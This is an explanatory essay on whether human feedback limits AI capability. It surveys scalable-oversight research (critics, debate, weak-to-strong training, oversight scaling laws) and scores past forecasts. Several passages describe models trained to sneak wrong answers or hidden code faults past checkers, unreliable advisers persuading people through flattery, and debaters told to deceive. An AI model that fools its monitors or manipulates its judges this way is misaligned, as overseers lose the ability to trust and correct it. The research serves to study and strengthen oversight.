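DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, without giving it human examples of reasoning to copy. According to the company's report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this training raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 71.0% with a single attempt per problem. Its answers also grew longer during training, and it began to go back and check its own work.

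We cannot tell from those two percentages whether the model learned to solve new problems. If the base model had a 15.6% chance on every problem, it would have solved about 93% of them at least once in 16 attempts, and training would only have made it more reliable. If it always solved 15.6% of the problems and never solved the others, most of the rise would come from new ability. Real models fall somewhere in between. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier paper from the same company, found that reinforcement learning made a smaller model's most common answer right more often but did not raise pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts.

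The R1 report also compared two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model scored 47.0% on AIME after reinforcement learning alone and 72.6% after training on R1's written solutions. Its size therefore did not limit it to the 47.0% it reached by trial and error.

### Equal pretraining loss, unequal scores

In late 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published the pretraining loss of successive models, which is the average negative log probability that a base model assigns to each actual next token. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. If pretraining fixed a model's abilities, models with the same loss should end up about equally capable.

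They did not. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the losses with scores on an internal index that combines many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
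| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal across the three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | as above | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | as above | 140 |

A loss of 0.902 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 41%. GPT-4.5 predicted better, at about 42%, but scored 12 points lower than o3. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it will be able to do, but not the most. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, uses the same data to attribute almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to what it did after pretraining, although loss has fallen much faster since early 2026.

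Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3. Reinforcement learning is the most likely main cause, but other things changed too. In *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, AI Futures guesses that OpenAI made its reasoning models by combining reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems with fine-tuning on high-quality data. If that data included solutions from people or stronger models, some of the gain would resemble distillation.

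The reasoning models also use more computation per answer because they write out long chains of thought first. This is only partly a rival explanation, because R1-Zero learned to write longer answers through reinforcement learning, and a model has to learn to use the extra length.

The loss figures have weaknesses too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) notes that OpenAI measured loss on text from its own codebase. Two models could predict that code equally well but differ in their knowledge of chemistry. The capability scores come mostly from Anthropic's internal benchmarks and, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*, are not directly comparable with the public index on which Anthropic based its own index.

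The timing of progress fits reasonably well with the idea that reinforcement learning drove it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best public scores began rising nearly twice as fast around April 2024, about when reasoning models arrived. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger observes that this speed-up was at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. The blogger suggests that Anthropic may have got the same boost from reinforcement learning later. Something all companies shared, such as better chips, would not easily explain the delay, but outsiders do not know when Anthropic expanded this training.

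These results are weak evidence about human feedback, because GPT-4o had already been through RLHF and o1 and o3 differed from it mainly in being trained on problems with checkable answers. The higher scores also don't show that training created the abilities behind them. Benchmarks usually count a single answer, so a model with the same knowledge and far better reliability would score higher too.

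### When a rare skill counts as new

Whether feedback training creates abilities depends partly on whether we count a skill that a model almost never shows as one it already has. If any probability above zero counts, training creates no abilities, but the ceiling set by the base model then excludes almost nothing, so it is no use for judging how capable a model can become.

A practical standard works better, because a model that answers correctly once in a million attempts lacks the skill for nearly every purpose. If each attempt costs a tenth of a cent, finding a correct answer costs about $1,000 on average, and somebody still has to recognise it. Researchers could fix a number of attempts in advance, say 10,000, and count a skill as new if the starting model never shows it in those attempts and the trained model shows it regularly. They would also need to check that the starting model's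 failures were not just a matter of format.

By this standard, training can create skills, and ProRL probably did so on some puzzles, although it used fewer attempts than that. The base model still matters a great deal because it determines which successes are common enough to reinforce. But this limit can move, since more attempts turn up rarer successes and practice on easier problems makes them more common. A plateau under one training method is therefore weak evidence that pretraining sets a ceiling, unless the plateau persists with richer problems and longer training.

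Human feedback can help a model learn even when all its answers are wrong. If all 1,600 attempts at a proof fail, a pass/fail check gives the model nothing to learn from, but a mathematician can say which attempt came closest. A mathematician can also correct an attempt by supplying a step that the model might not have found in a million tries. Training on corrections is like distillation with a person as the teacher, so what the person knows matters more than what the model could already produce.

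## Can help for human judges raise the limit?

People who cannot judge an answer unaided can sometimes judge it with help from an AI model. If the help lets them tell better answers from worse ones, it raises any ceiling their judgement had set. In several experiments, help made judges more accurate, at least on some tasks. But these experiments mostly measured the judges' accuracy, and did not test whether a model trained on assisted judgements becomes more capable than one trained on unassisted ones.

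### Why checking might stay ahead

Researchers call these methods scalable oversight. Jan Leike, who managed such work at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, made the hopeful case for it in a July 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024). He argues that judging an answer is easier than writing it, so the person does the judging. An AI assistant can then help the person judge. Judging the assistant's help should be easier still, so another assistant could help with that, and so on.

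Suppose a model writes a 2,000-line program and a reviewer cannot tell whether it works. If an assistant points out that line 412 divides by the length of a list that may be empty, the reviewer needs to check only that line. If hints like this helped reviewers who had been guessing to pick the better of two programs 75% of the time, their feedback could help the model improve again. This works only if the assistant finds real flaws and the reviewer can confirm them.

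### Critique

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 to find faults in programs that ChatGPT had written. They called it CriticGPT and built it in four steps:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and wrote down what each bug was.
2. The same contractors ranked several critiques of the altered program. They knew where the bug was, so they could easily tell which critiques had caught it.
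3. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and trained the critic against it.
4. For each new program, a search through 28 samples chose the final critique, weighing its reward score against the number of problems it raised.

Contractors preferred the models' critiques to other contractors' more than 80% of the time on the inserted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time on bugs that people had already caught in their ordinary work. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program, but they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than the models did. The team put this down mainly to shorter reviews and gaps in the reviewers' knowledge of software libraries. CriticGPT still missed many bugs. On the tenth of programs where a separate bug classifier was most confidently wrong, critics caught the inserted bug about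 54% of the time.

CriticGPT also reported more imaginary bugs than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques removed some of these false alarms, and other contractors preferred the edited critiques to ones written without its help 60% of the time. False alarms can harm training because trainers sometimes mislabel answers after reading about a bug that does not exist, as OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges.

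The researchers then tried the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers such a low rating only 6% of the time. This comparison favors the critic, because the 24% comes only from answers in which it had reported a problem. But most of those answers were not code, so the critic's skill carried over to other kinds of work.

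Another experiment is closer to what a rater does in RLHF. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one right and one wrong, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Critiques of both solutions did not help them significantly. Leike summed up the evidence on whether critics make judges more accurate as a "resounding 'maybe'". The researchers sampled ChatGPT many times to get solutions to these problems but used only one critique of each solution, so a critic with more computing power might have done better. Even so, this result is more informative about a ceiling than the 80% figure, because the judges had to choose between answers they found hard to tell apart.

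According to MIT News, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a professor at MIT, told *Wired* that CriticGPT "might lead to big jumps in individual capabilities". OpenAI was more guarded in its announcement, conceding that even an expert with a model's help may be unable to judge the answer to an extremely complex task.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's successor to CriticGPT. Unlike CriticGPT, the new model can read a whole software project and run its code. These abilities made it catch more critical bugs and raise fewer false alarms. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Inside the company, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments.

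The team deliberately let this reviewer miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a noisy tool. But when a check scores a model's code during training, the team wants it to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises more false alarms. The reviewer's record with engineers is therefore good evidence that AI critique is useful, but it does not measure how much critique improves a model in training.

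### Debate

A critic may be wrong, and a person may not notice, so debate adds an opponent. Two models argue for different answers and try to expose each other's errors, and a judge picks the winner. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than true ones.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judges could not. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one, over three rounds and at most 900 words in total. A software tool marked which of their quotations appeared in the story. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

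| Help for the judge | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Guessing would give 50%. An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed more than half of the gap for AI judges.

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by sampling many arguments and keeping those that another model predicted a judge would find most convincing. With a single adviser, this made judges less accurate, much as RLHF made people approve more wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiments. With two debaters, it made judges more accurate, because the debater with the right answer benefited more. If this result held under long training, developers could train models to persuade a judge without the usual loss of quality. But Khan and colleagues selected arguments from fixed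 models and did not train the debaters against the judge.

The judges in this experiment lacked information, which is different from lacking ability. A verified quotation can settle a question about a story, but there may be nothing comparable to quote in a dispute over a long mathematical argument. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate beat a single adviser on every task they tried. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. When the judge and debaters had the same information, debate only sometimes improved on the judge answering alone.

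A single AI adviser can make people's judgments worse if they cannot tell whether to trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of the questions with an AI adviser. Some advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. When they did not, the unreliable adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%. Arguing for the truth gave advisers an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

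Jones and colleagues did not test debate, where an opponent could have challenged the bad advice. Their results apply more directly to critique, where raters usually have one assistant and seldom find out whether they judged correctly. Developers could mix in questions with known answers to teach raters when to trust the assistant. This would work less well for questions harder than any the developers know the answers to.

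### Answers that are easier to check

Developers can also train a model to write answers that people find easier to judge. Leike described an experiment using primary-school maths problems. An "honest" model was trained to write correct solutions that a small checking model would accept, while a "sneaky" model was trained to get wrong solutions past the same checker. The checker was trained to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones.

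People then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. As this training went on, they became faster and more accurate. When the researchers trained the honest model only to be correct, people judged its solutions less accurately. But the model that wrote checkable solutions also solved fewer problems than it could have. Leike suspected this was because the model had to do all its thinking in a form the small checker could follow. He suggested letting it think freely first and then write a clear solution, which the team had not tried. Until someone fixes this loss of performance, the method makes answers easier to judge partly by limiting the model's ability to solve problems.

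### Written principles and rubrics

With AI feedback, a model does the judging. Anthropic introduced the best-known version, Constitutional AI, in a 2022 paper by Yuntao Bai and colleagues. A model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised each reply against a written principle, rewrote it, and then trained on the rewrites. A model then compared pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replaced human comparisons of harmlessness. People still supplied the comparisons of helpfulness.

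In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI labels with human ones by training one model to summarise text using human preferences and another using an AI model's preferences. People preferred the first to the starting model 73% of the time and the second 71% of the time, and had no preference between the two trained models. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) reports that AI feedback worked even when the judging model and the model in training had the same starting point. A model can therefore improve using a judge no more capable than itself, as one would expect if judging is easier than doing. But people decided which summaries were best, so the comparison could not have revealed improvements that people cannot recognise.

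A rubric splits one difficult judgement into many easy ones. In a specialist's rubric for advice about chest pain, an answer might earn 2 points for asking when the pain began, earn 5 for telling the patient to call an ambulance if it spreads to the arm, and lose 5 for recommending an unsafe drug dose. A rater who could not choose between two whole answers can check each item. An AI judge can too, so one specialist's rubric can be used to score thousands of attempts. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained models this way in medicine and science, and these did better than models trained on a single overall score from an AI judge.

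But the specialist has to know in advance what a good answer contains. If a model asks a useful question that is not in the rubric, it gets no credit. Silver and Sutton see the same problem in prejudgement, except that here the specialist judges before the answer exists. A rubric can apply the best available expertise to every judgement, which raises a ceiling set by ordinary raters, but it does not by itself enable a model to surpass the expert who wrote it.

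Developers can also combine these aids with an ordinary reward model. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models at Meta to critique each answer in writing as well as score it. They reasoned that a score alone makes poor use of a language model's ability to assess an answer in words.

### A strong student with a weak teacher

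Better judging may matter less if a model can learn what its judges meant despite their mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model as the human judge. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, errors included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels.

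They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the large model would reach 90% if trained on correct labels. If the large model, as the student, reaches 75% when trained on the teacher's labels, it has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 50% of the gap. A student that copied the teacher exactly would also be right 60% of the time, so it would recover none of the gap.

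Students outperformed their teachers in almost every case. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. The researchers then added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for keeping to its own confident predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. In the example above, recovering 80% of the gap would put the student at 84%.

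Students did much worse at predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the task closest to RLHF. They usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, or 3 points in the example. The extra term did not help on every task, but other changes helped here. One was to train the student on the text of the answers first, without the preferences, which raised recovery by 10 to 20 percentage points. Leike took the poor result as some evidence that RLHF will not scale by default once models are clearly more capable than their raters. He added that models had not reached that point in 2024, when people could still usually tell whether a chatbot's answer was good.

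Even perfect recovery would bring the student only to the level it could reach with correct labels. Burns and colleagues describe the teacher's job as bringing out what the student already knows. The method could therefore remove a ceiling set by the judges but leave the one set by the base model.

A small model may also be a poor stand-in for a person. A large model can easily predict what a human judge would say, because its pretraining text is full of human opinions and mistakes, but it has had much less practice at predicting a small model's mistakes. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors. Burns and colleagues suspect that human errors would be easier to copy, in which case a student might learn to say what its raters believe. The pretraining text also contained many good human answers to tasks like those in the tests. There would be no such examples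 for a task that no person can do well, so the relevant knowledge might be harder to bring out. Both differences suggest that the experiments overstate what human teachers could achieve with a far more capable student.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeated the experiment with openly available models, using 12 teacher-student pairs on 15 of the language tasks. According to the paper, a student that is right 60% of the time can reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is right 70% of the time because the two answer different questions correctly. If, out of 100 questions, the teacher is right on all 60 that the student gets right, it can add at most 10. If both are right on only 35, at least one of them is right on 95, which leaves the student much more room to improve. The experiments supported this, since students gained more from teachers whose mistakes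 differed from their own.

### When helpers make the same mistakes

The same reasoning applies to every kind of help. Suppose a human reviewer and an AI critic each miss 30% of serious flaws. If they miss flaws independently, only 9% get past both. If they miss the same flaws, 30% still get through, and adding more critics that miss those flaws would not help.

Models learn from human text and often from human ratings, so they may pick up the raters' misconceptions. *Great Models Think Alike* found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe, including AI feedback, debate and weak-to-strong training, and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions that would make one fail would make others fail too. Their argument is about safety and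 rests on analysis rather than experiment, but it gives a reason not to count three aids to judgement as three independent checks.

Help can also introduce a mistake that all the raters share. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new and consistent ones, which could make RLHF worse. If all the raters read the same critic and it criticizes an unusual but correct way of writing a program, collecting more ratings will only reinforce the error.

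### Does judging improve as fast as the models?

Assistants improve as models do, but so do the models whose answers they help to judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured which side gains more. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player with a lead of D points wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

so a lead of 400 points gives a 91% chance of winning. They gave each AI model one rating as a judge and another as the model being judged, then plotted both against its general ability.

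An invented example shows why the slopes matter. Suppose a judge starts 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time. Both sides then gain 400 points of general ability. If that gain adds 40 points to the judge's rating and 400 to the other side's, the judge ends up 160 points behind and wins 28% of the time. If it adds 400 to the judge's rating and nothing to the other side's, the judge wins 97% of the time.

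Engels and colleagues found a favourable pattern in debate, where more capable models were better judges while the debaters' overall rating stayed flat. In a game about hiding a fault in a program, greater capability helped the model that wrote the fault more than the one that looked for it. This result is less worrying than it sounds, because the stronger models were more likely to produce a working fault but no better at hiding it.

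The team also modelled a chain in which a weak model judges a somewhat stronger one, which then judges a stronger one still. Every link must succeed, so four links that each succeed 90% of the time give a 66% chance overall. For a final model 400 points above the first judge, they estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, even with the best number of links, compared with 50% for a judge who tossed a coin.

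That estimate gives little support to stacking one assistant on another, at least across so large a gap. But it assumes that the fitted lines continue, and it comes from simple games in which the researchers had told one side to deceive. The measure of general ability also came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, so it may partly reflect what people like rather than what the chatbots can do.

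Other evidence is more favourable to judging. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that larger models improved more at criticising summaries than at writing them. Trębacz and colleagues found that their code reviewer could catch many known serious problems using a small fraction of the computation that went into writing the code, because finding one fault takes less searching than writing a correct program.

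The researchers also found that, as they cut the reviewer's computation, it lost accuracy faster on code written by OpenAI's coding model than on code written by people. Its comments led to a change 46% of the time on the model's code and 53% of the time on people's. The reviewer and the coding model are the same underlying model, so the researchers expect both to improve together and are watching whether the reviewer keeps its advantage. Their test with different amounts of computation included only problems that people had already confirmed, so it could not measure how well the reviewer finds mistakes that people would have missed without it, which are the ones that matter most for a ceiling set by human judgement.

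## How have the forecasts compared with later results?

Results up to December 2026 are strong evidence against forecasts of a low ceiling, and they fit the forecast that practice with automatic checks would drive much of the progress. They are much weaker evidence on whether human feedback alone has a ceiling, because developers combine it with other training and rarely disclose the mixture.

### What the forecasters predicted

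Gary Smith made one forecast in March 2022, while he was testing GPT-3, and another in June 2023, in Mind Matters' *The LLM Deep Fake*. Gary Marcus published seven forecasts about GPT-4 on Christmas Day 2022, before OpenAI released it. He quotes and scores them himself in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* (2025).

Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* in July 2022. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She considered a method she called human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT), in which one large model learns many kinds of difficult work by reinforcement learning. In the essay, she assumed that the method would work and warned about losing control of the resulting model.

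Silver and Sutton made their claims in April 2025. The most recent forecasts come from September 2026, when Patel (2026) interviewed three researchers for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. They were John Schulman, who led the RLHF work behind ChatGPT and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines; Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra; and Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten. 张's Chinese news report on the discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远*, gives their timelines.

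| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Conditions | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, March 2022 | Labellers would correct the answers to his latest questions, but the model would still not understand the world | Corrections by the next day | Wrong about the corrections; "understand" is too vague to score |
| Smith in Mind Matters, June 2023 | ChatGPT's "immutable inadequacies will persist", and novel questions will easily expose them | No date or failure rate | Too vague to score |
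| Marcus, December 2022 | Seven "dark predictions" | Six about GPT-4, one about AI in general | Mostly right about GPT-4 (see the next table) |
| Cotra, July 2022 | "HFDT scales far": it would eventually produce models that advance science by themselves | Bigger models and harder tasks, but the same basic method | Open |
| Silver and Sutton, April 2025 | Progress from supervised learning on human data alone is "demonstrably slowing" | A claim about the time of writing | Fitted OpenAI's figures then, but not in 2026 |
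| Silver and Sutton, April 2025 | Experience will become "the dominant medium of improvement" | No date, but the change is "imminent" | Right direction in mathematics and code; "dominant" is too vague to score |
| Silver and Sutton, April 2025 | Human prejudgement "usually" leads to a ceiling | No date or level | Untested |
| Schulman, September 2026 | AI will surpass top experts at all mental work done on a computer | Possibly within 3 to 4 years | Not due until 2029 or 2030 |
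| Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill, September 2026 | A tenfold rise in AI researchers' productivity is credible | Within 2 years | Not due until September 2028 |

Cotra's forecast is hard to use as evidence about human feedback because her definition of HFDT also allowed other measures of performance. If a model trained on both human ratings and unit tests transformed science, she would have been right, but we still wouldn't know whether training on ratings alone would have been enough.

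### Forecasts that no result could refute

Smith's 2023 forecast included a good test. He told ChatGPT that a box held one card that was red on both sides, one that was blue on both sides, and one that was red on one side and green on the other. He then asked for the chance that a card drawn with a red side showing was green on the other side. The answer is 1/3, because only one of the three red sides has green behind it. ChatGPT answered 0% in April 2023 and gave three different wrong answers in June.

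Smith expected OpenAI to fix this answer, and proposed changing the colours or the number of cards to see whether the model had learned anything more general. With a second all-red card, for example, there would be five red sides and the answer would be 1/5. He did not say how many variations a model would have to get right, so a single failure would seem to confirm his forecast, but no number of correct answers would refute it.

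Several of Marcus's predictions have the same problem, although they were more accurate.

| Marcus's prediction | For GPT-4 | For later models |
|---|---|---|
| It will be hard to control and make "shake-your-head stupid errors" | Right | Such errors persist, but he gave no rate |
| Reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world will be "unreliable" | Right | Wrong for much of mathematics by 2026 |
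| "Fluent hallucinations will still be common" | Right | They persist, but "common" has no threshold |
| Other software will not be able to use its output reliably | Partly right | Increasingly wrong |
| It will not be a general intelligence, beat the program Cicero at Diplomacy without aids, or reliably drive a car | Right | Applied only to GPT-4 |
| Alignment with human values will remain "a critical, unsolved problem" | Right | Still right |
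| Language models will be only part of the solution, and scaling will help "only to a point" | Open | Open |

OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 technical report that the model still hallucinated and was not fully reliable, so Marcus was right about the model he had named. In November 2025, he argued that nearly all of his predictions remained true of every major model since. One of his examples was a conversation from the previous day about a nonexistent seahorse emoji.

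An example like that shows that a failure can still happen, but not how often. Suppose one model makes an absurd mistake in 20% of its answers and a later one in 0.1%. The later model is 200 times less likely to make one, but if people ask it a billion questions, it will still make a million absurd mistakes, enough for a critic to find a new one every day.

His prediction about other software has not held up well. OpenAI's code reviewer, for example, was already working on other companies' software at large scale in 2025. Marcus's last prediction is harder to judge. Reasoning models improved through reinforcement learning as well as scaling, which supports his view that scaling alone was not enough. But he expected progress to come from systems with more built-in knowledge and structure, and these models learned to reason with very little of either.

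### A proof that nobody could have patched in

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

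Smith had attributed better answers to the people who supplied them. That cannot explain this result, because nobody had a proof to supply. The result also shows that a system built around a language model can go beyond what people already know, at least in mathematics.

The result fits Silver and Sutton's expectation that learners with automatic checks would make discoveries, because a proof checker judged it. It does not show that human ratings scale. A checker could have provided reward during Claude's training or helped Claude find faulty steps while working on the proof. Even a model trained entirely on human ratings could benefit from the second use. Outsiders do not know how much each use contributed.

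People also contributed outside training. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that Alpöge guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end. Alpöge's advice could steer the search without changing the model's parameters.

Even in mathematics, the checker tests only part of what people value in a proof. It can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones, but mathematicians have to judge for themselves whether the proof helps anyone understand prime numbers.

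### Forecasts judged by events

Forecasting contests score forecasters' probabilities against what later happens. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus, using questions from May to August 2026. The professionals' team led by 0.26 points per question, which was a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small in spring 2026 but 20 points a year before that.

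A persuasive but wrong forecast earns no credit, so the bots' progress is hard to dismiss as models learning to please people. They also improved in a field where no proof checker can give the answer in advance. But this progress doesn't show how the bots learned. Developers can train a model on old questions whose outcomes are known, and much of its background knowledge comes from pretraining. Averaging also improves the forecasts of a team of bots, as it does for a team of people.

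The result fits Silver and Sutton's case for grounded rewards better than it fits a case for expert ratings, but matching professionals is not evidence that a model can go far beyond them.

### METR's measurements of longer tasks

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 update from the evaluation group METR, concludes that abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. When a test becomes too easy, its maximum score can look like a ceiling in the model.

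METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Most successes are scored automatically, so a longer horizon shows progress on tasks with a clear result, but not necessarily on work that only an expert reader can assess.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length.

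The speed of improvement is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) changed how METR estimates how long people need for the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of ten hours might be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, that could bias the doubling time too, but the analysis could not test for this.

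These measurements are evidence that models had not reached a general ceiling by 2026. They can't separate the effect of human ratings from that of unit tests, which are easiest to use in software.

### Was learning from human data slowing down?

Silver and Sutton argued that most of the high-quality human data that could improve a strong model had been used or soon would be. Pretraining loss is one way to check that claim. According to Cotra and Denain, the loss of OpenAI's base models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

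GPT-4o's loss of 0.902 corresponds to a typical probability of 40.6% for the correct next token. A year of progress would raise that to 41.5% at the slower rate or 47.4% at the faster rate.

The claim was therefore reasonable for OpenAI when Silver and Sutton made it. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in April 2023 that the era of ever larger models was ending, and Smith quoted this remark to support his own view. But the loss later fell, which suggests that pretraining had not reached a lasting limit.

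Poor execution could explain the slow years. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that a model from around March 2026 brought together two years of research. On this account, ordinary research progress accumulated while OpenAI could not use it, and the delayed gains then appeared within a few months. The account fits the dates well, but gw offers it only as a starting hypothesis.

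METR's cautions about the speed-up, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports, are substantial:

- The estimated speed-up ranges from about four to ten times, depending on how researchers fit the trend.
- Neither METR's capability index nor Epoch AI's shows a matching break in early 2026.
- Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in earlier years.
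- OpenAI and Anthropic measured their losses on different data, so their figures are not directly comparable.

In a research note of 5 December, METR offers a hypothesis for why the capability indexes show no break. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as a long chain of thought. This skill raises benchmark scores, but pretraining loss does not measure it. If OpenAI's earlier progress came mainly from better use of output tokens, benchmark scores could have risen steadily while the loss hardly changed. METR's research notes receive less review than its full reports.

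OpenAI's measurement also used only a small amount of text, all from its own codebase, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Raschka suggests that some of the improvement may come from working out how much code to include in pretraining, which might help less in other fields.

OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a passage has a total loss of 900, its average loss per token is 0.90 when it is split into 1,000 tokens and 1.00 when it is split into 900. If OpenAI did not adjust for this, the change could have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the later speed-up look larger.

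Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tested the worry about code on 19 models whose weights anyone can download. His conclusions about how capability relates to loss stayed about the same whether he measured loss on web pages, code or other text. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's choice of code is the full explanation, although OpenAI's models could differ from these 19.

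The fall in loss also does not show that human writing alone was enough. Pretraining collections can include text written by AI models, and OpenAI has not published its data mixture. Silver and Sutton referred to progress driven "solely" by supervised learning from human data, so gains from a mixture of human and AI text would not strictly refute their claim. The loss does not measure the effect of human ratings either, because they enter training only after pretraining. A better base model may raise the level that feedback can reach, but it does not show how much further feedback can improve that model.

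Their forecast about experience has done better. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four capability measures. For those three, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted the data best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

It is debatable whether reasoning models learn from experience in the sense Silver and Sutton meant. These models train mostly on prepared problems, while Silver and Sutton wanted agents to learn from years of continuous interaction with the world. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton is still pursuing that goal at a new company, Oak Lab, and that he calls synthetic data "a big mistake". A sceptic of language models could therefore accept all the gains from reasoning models and still say that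 the era Silver and Sutton predicted has not begun.

### Gains that only people can judge

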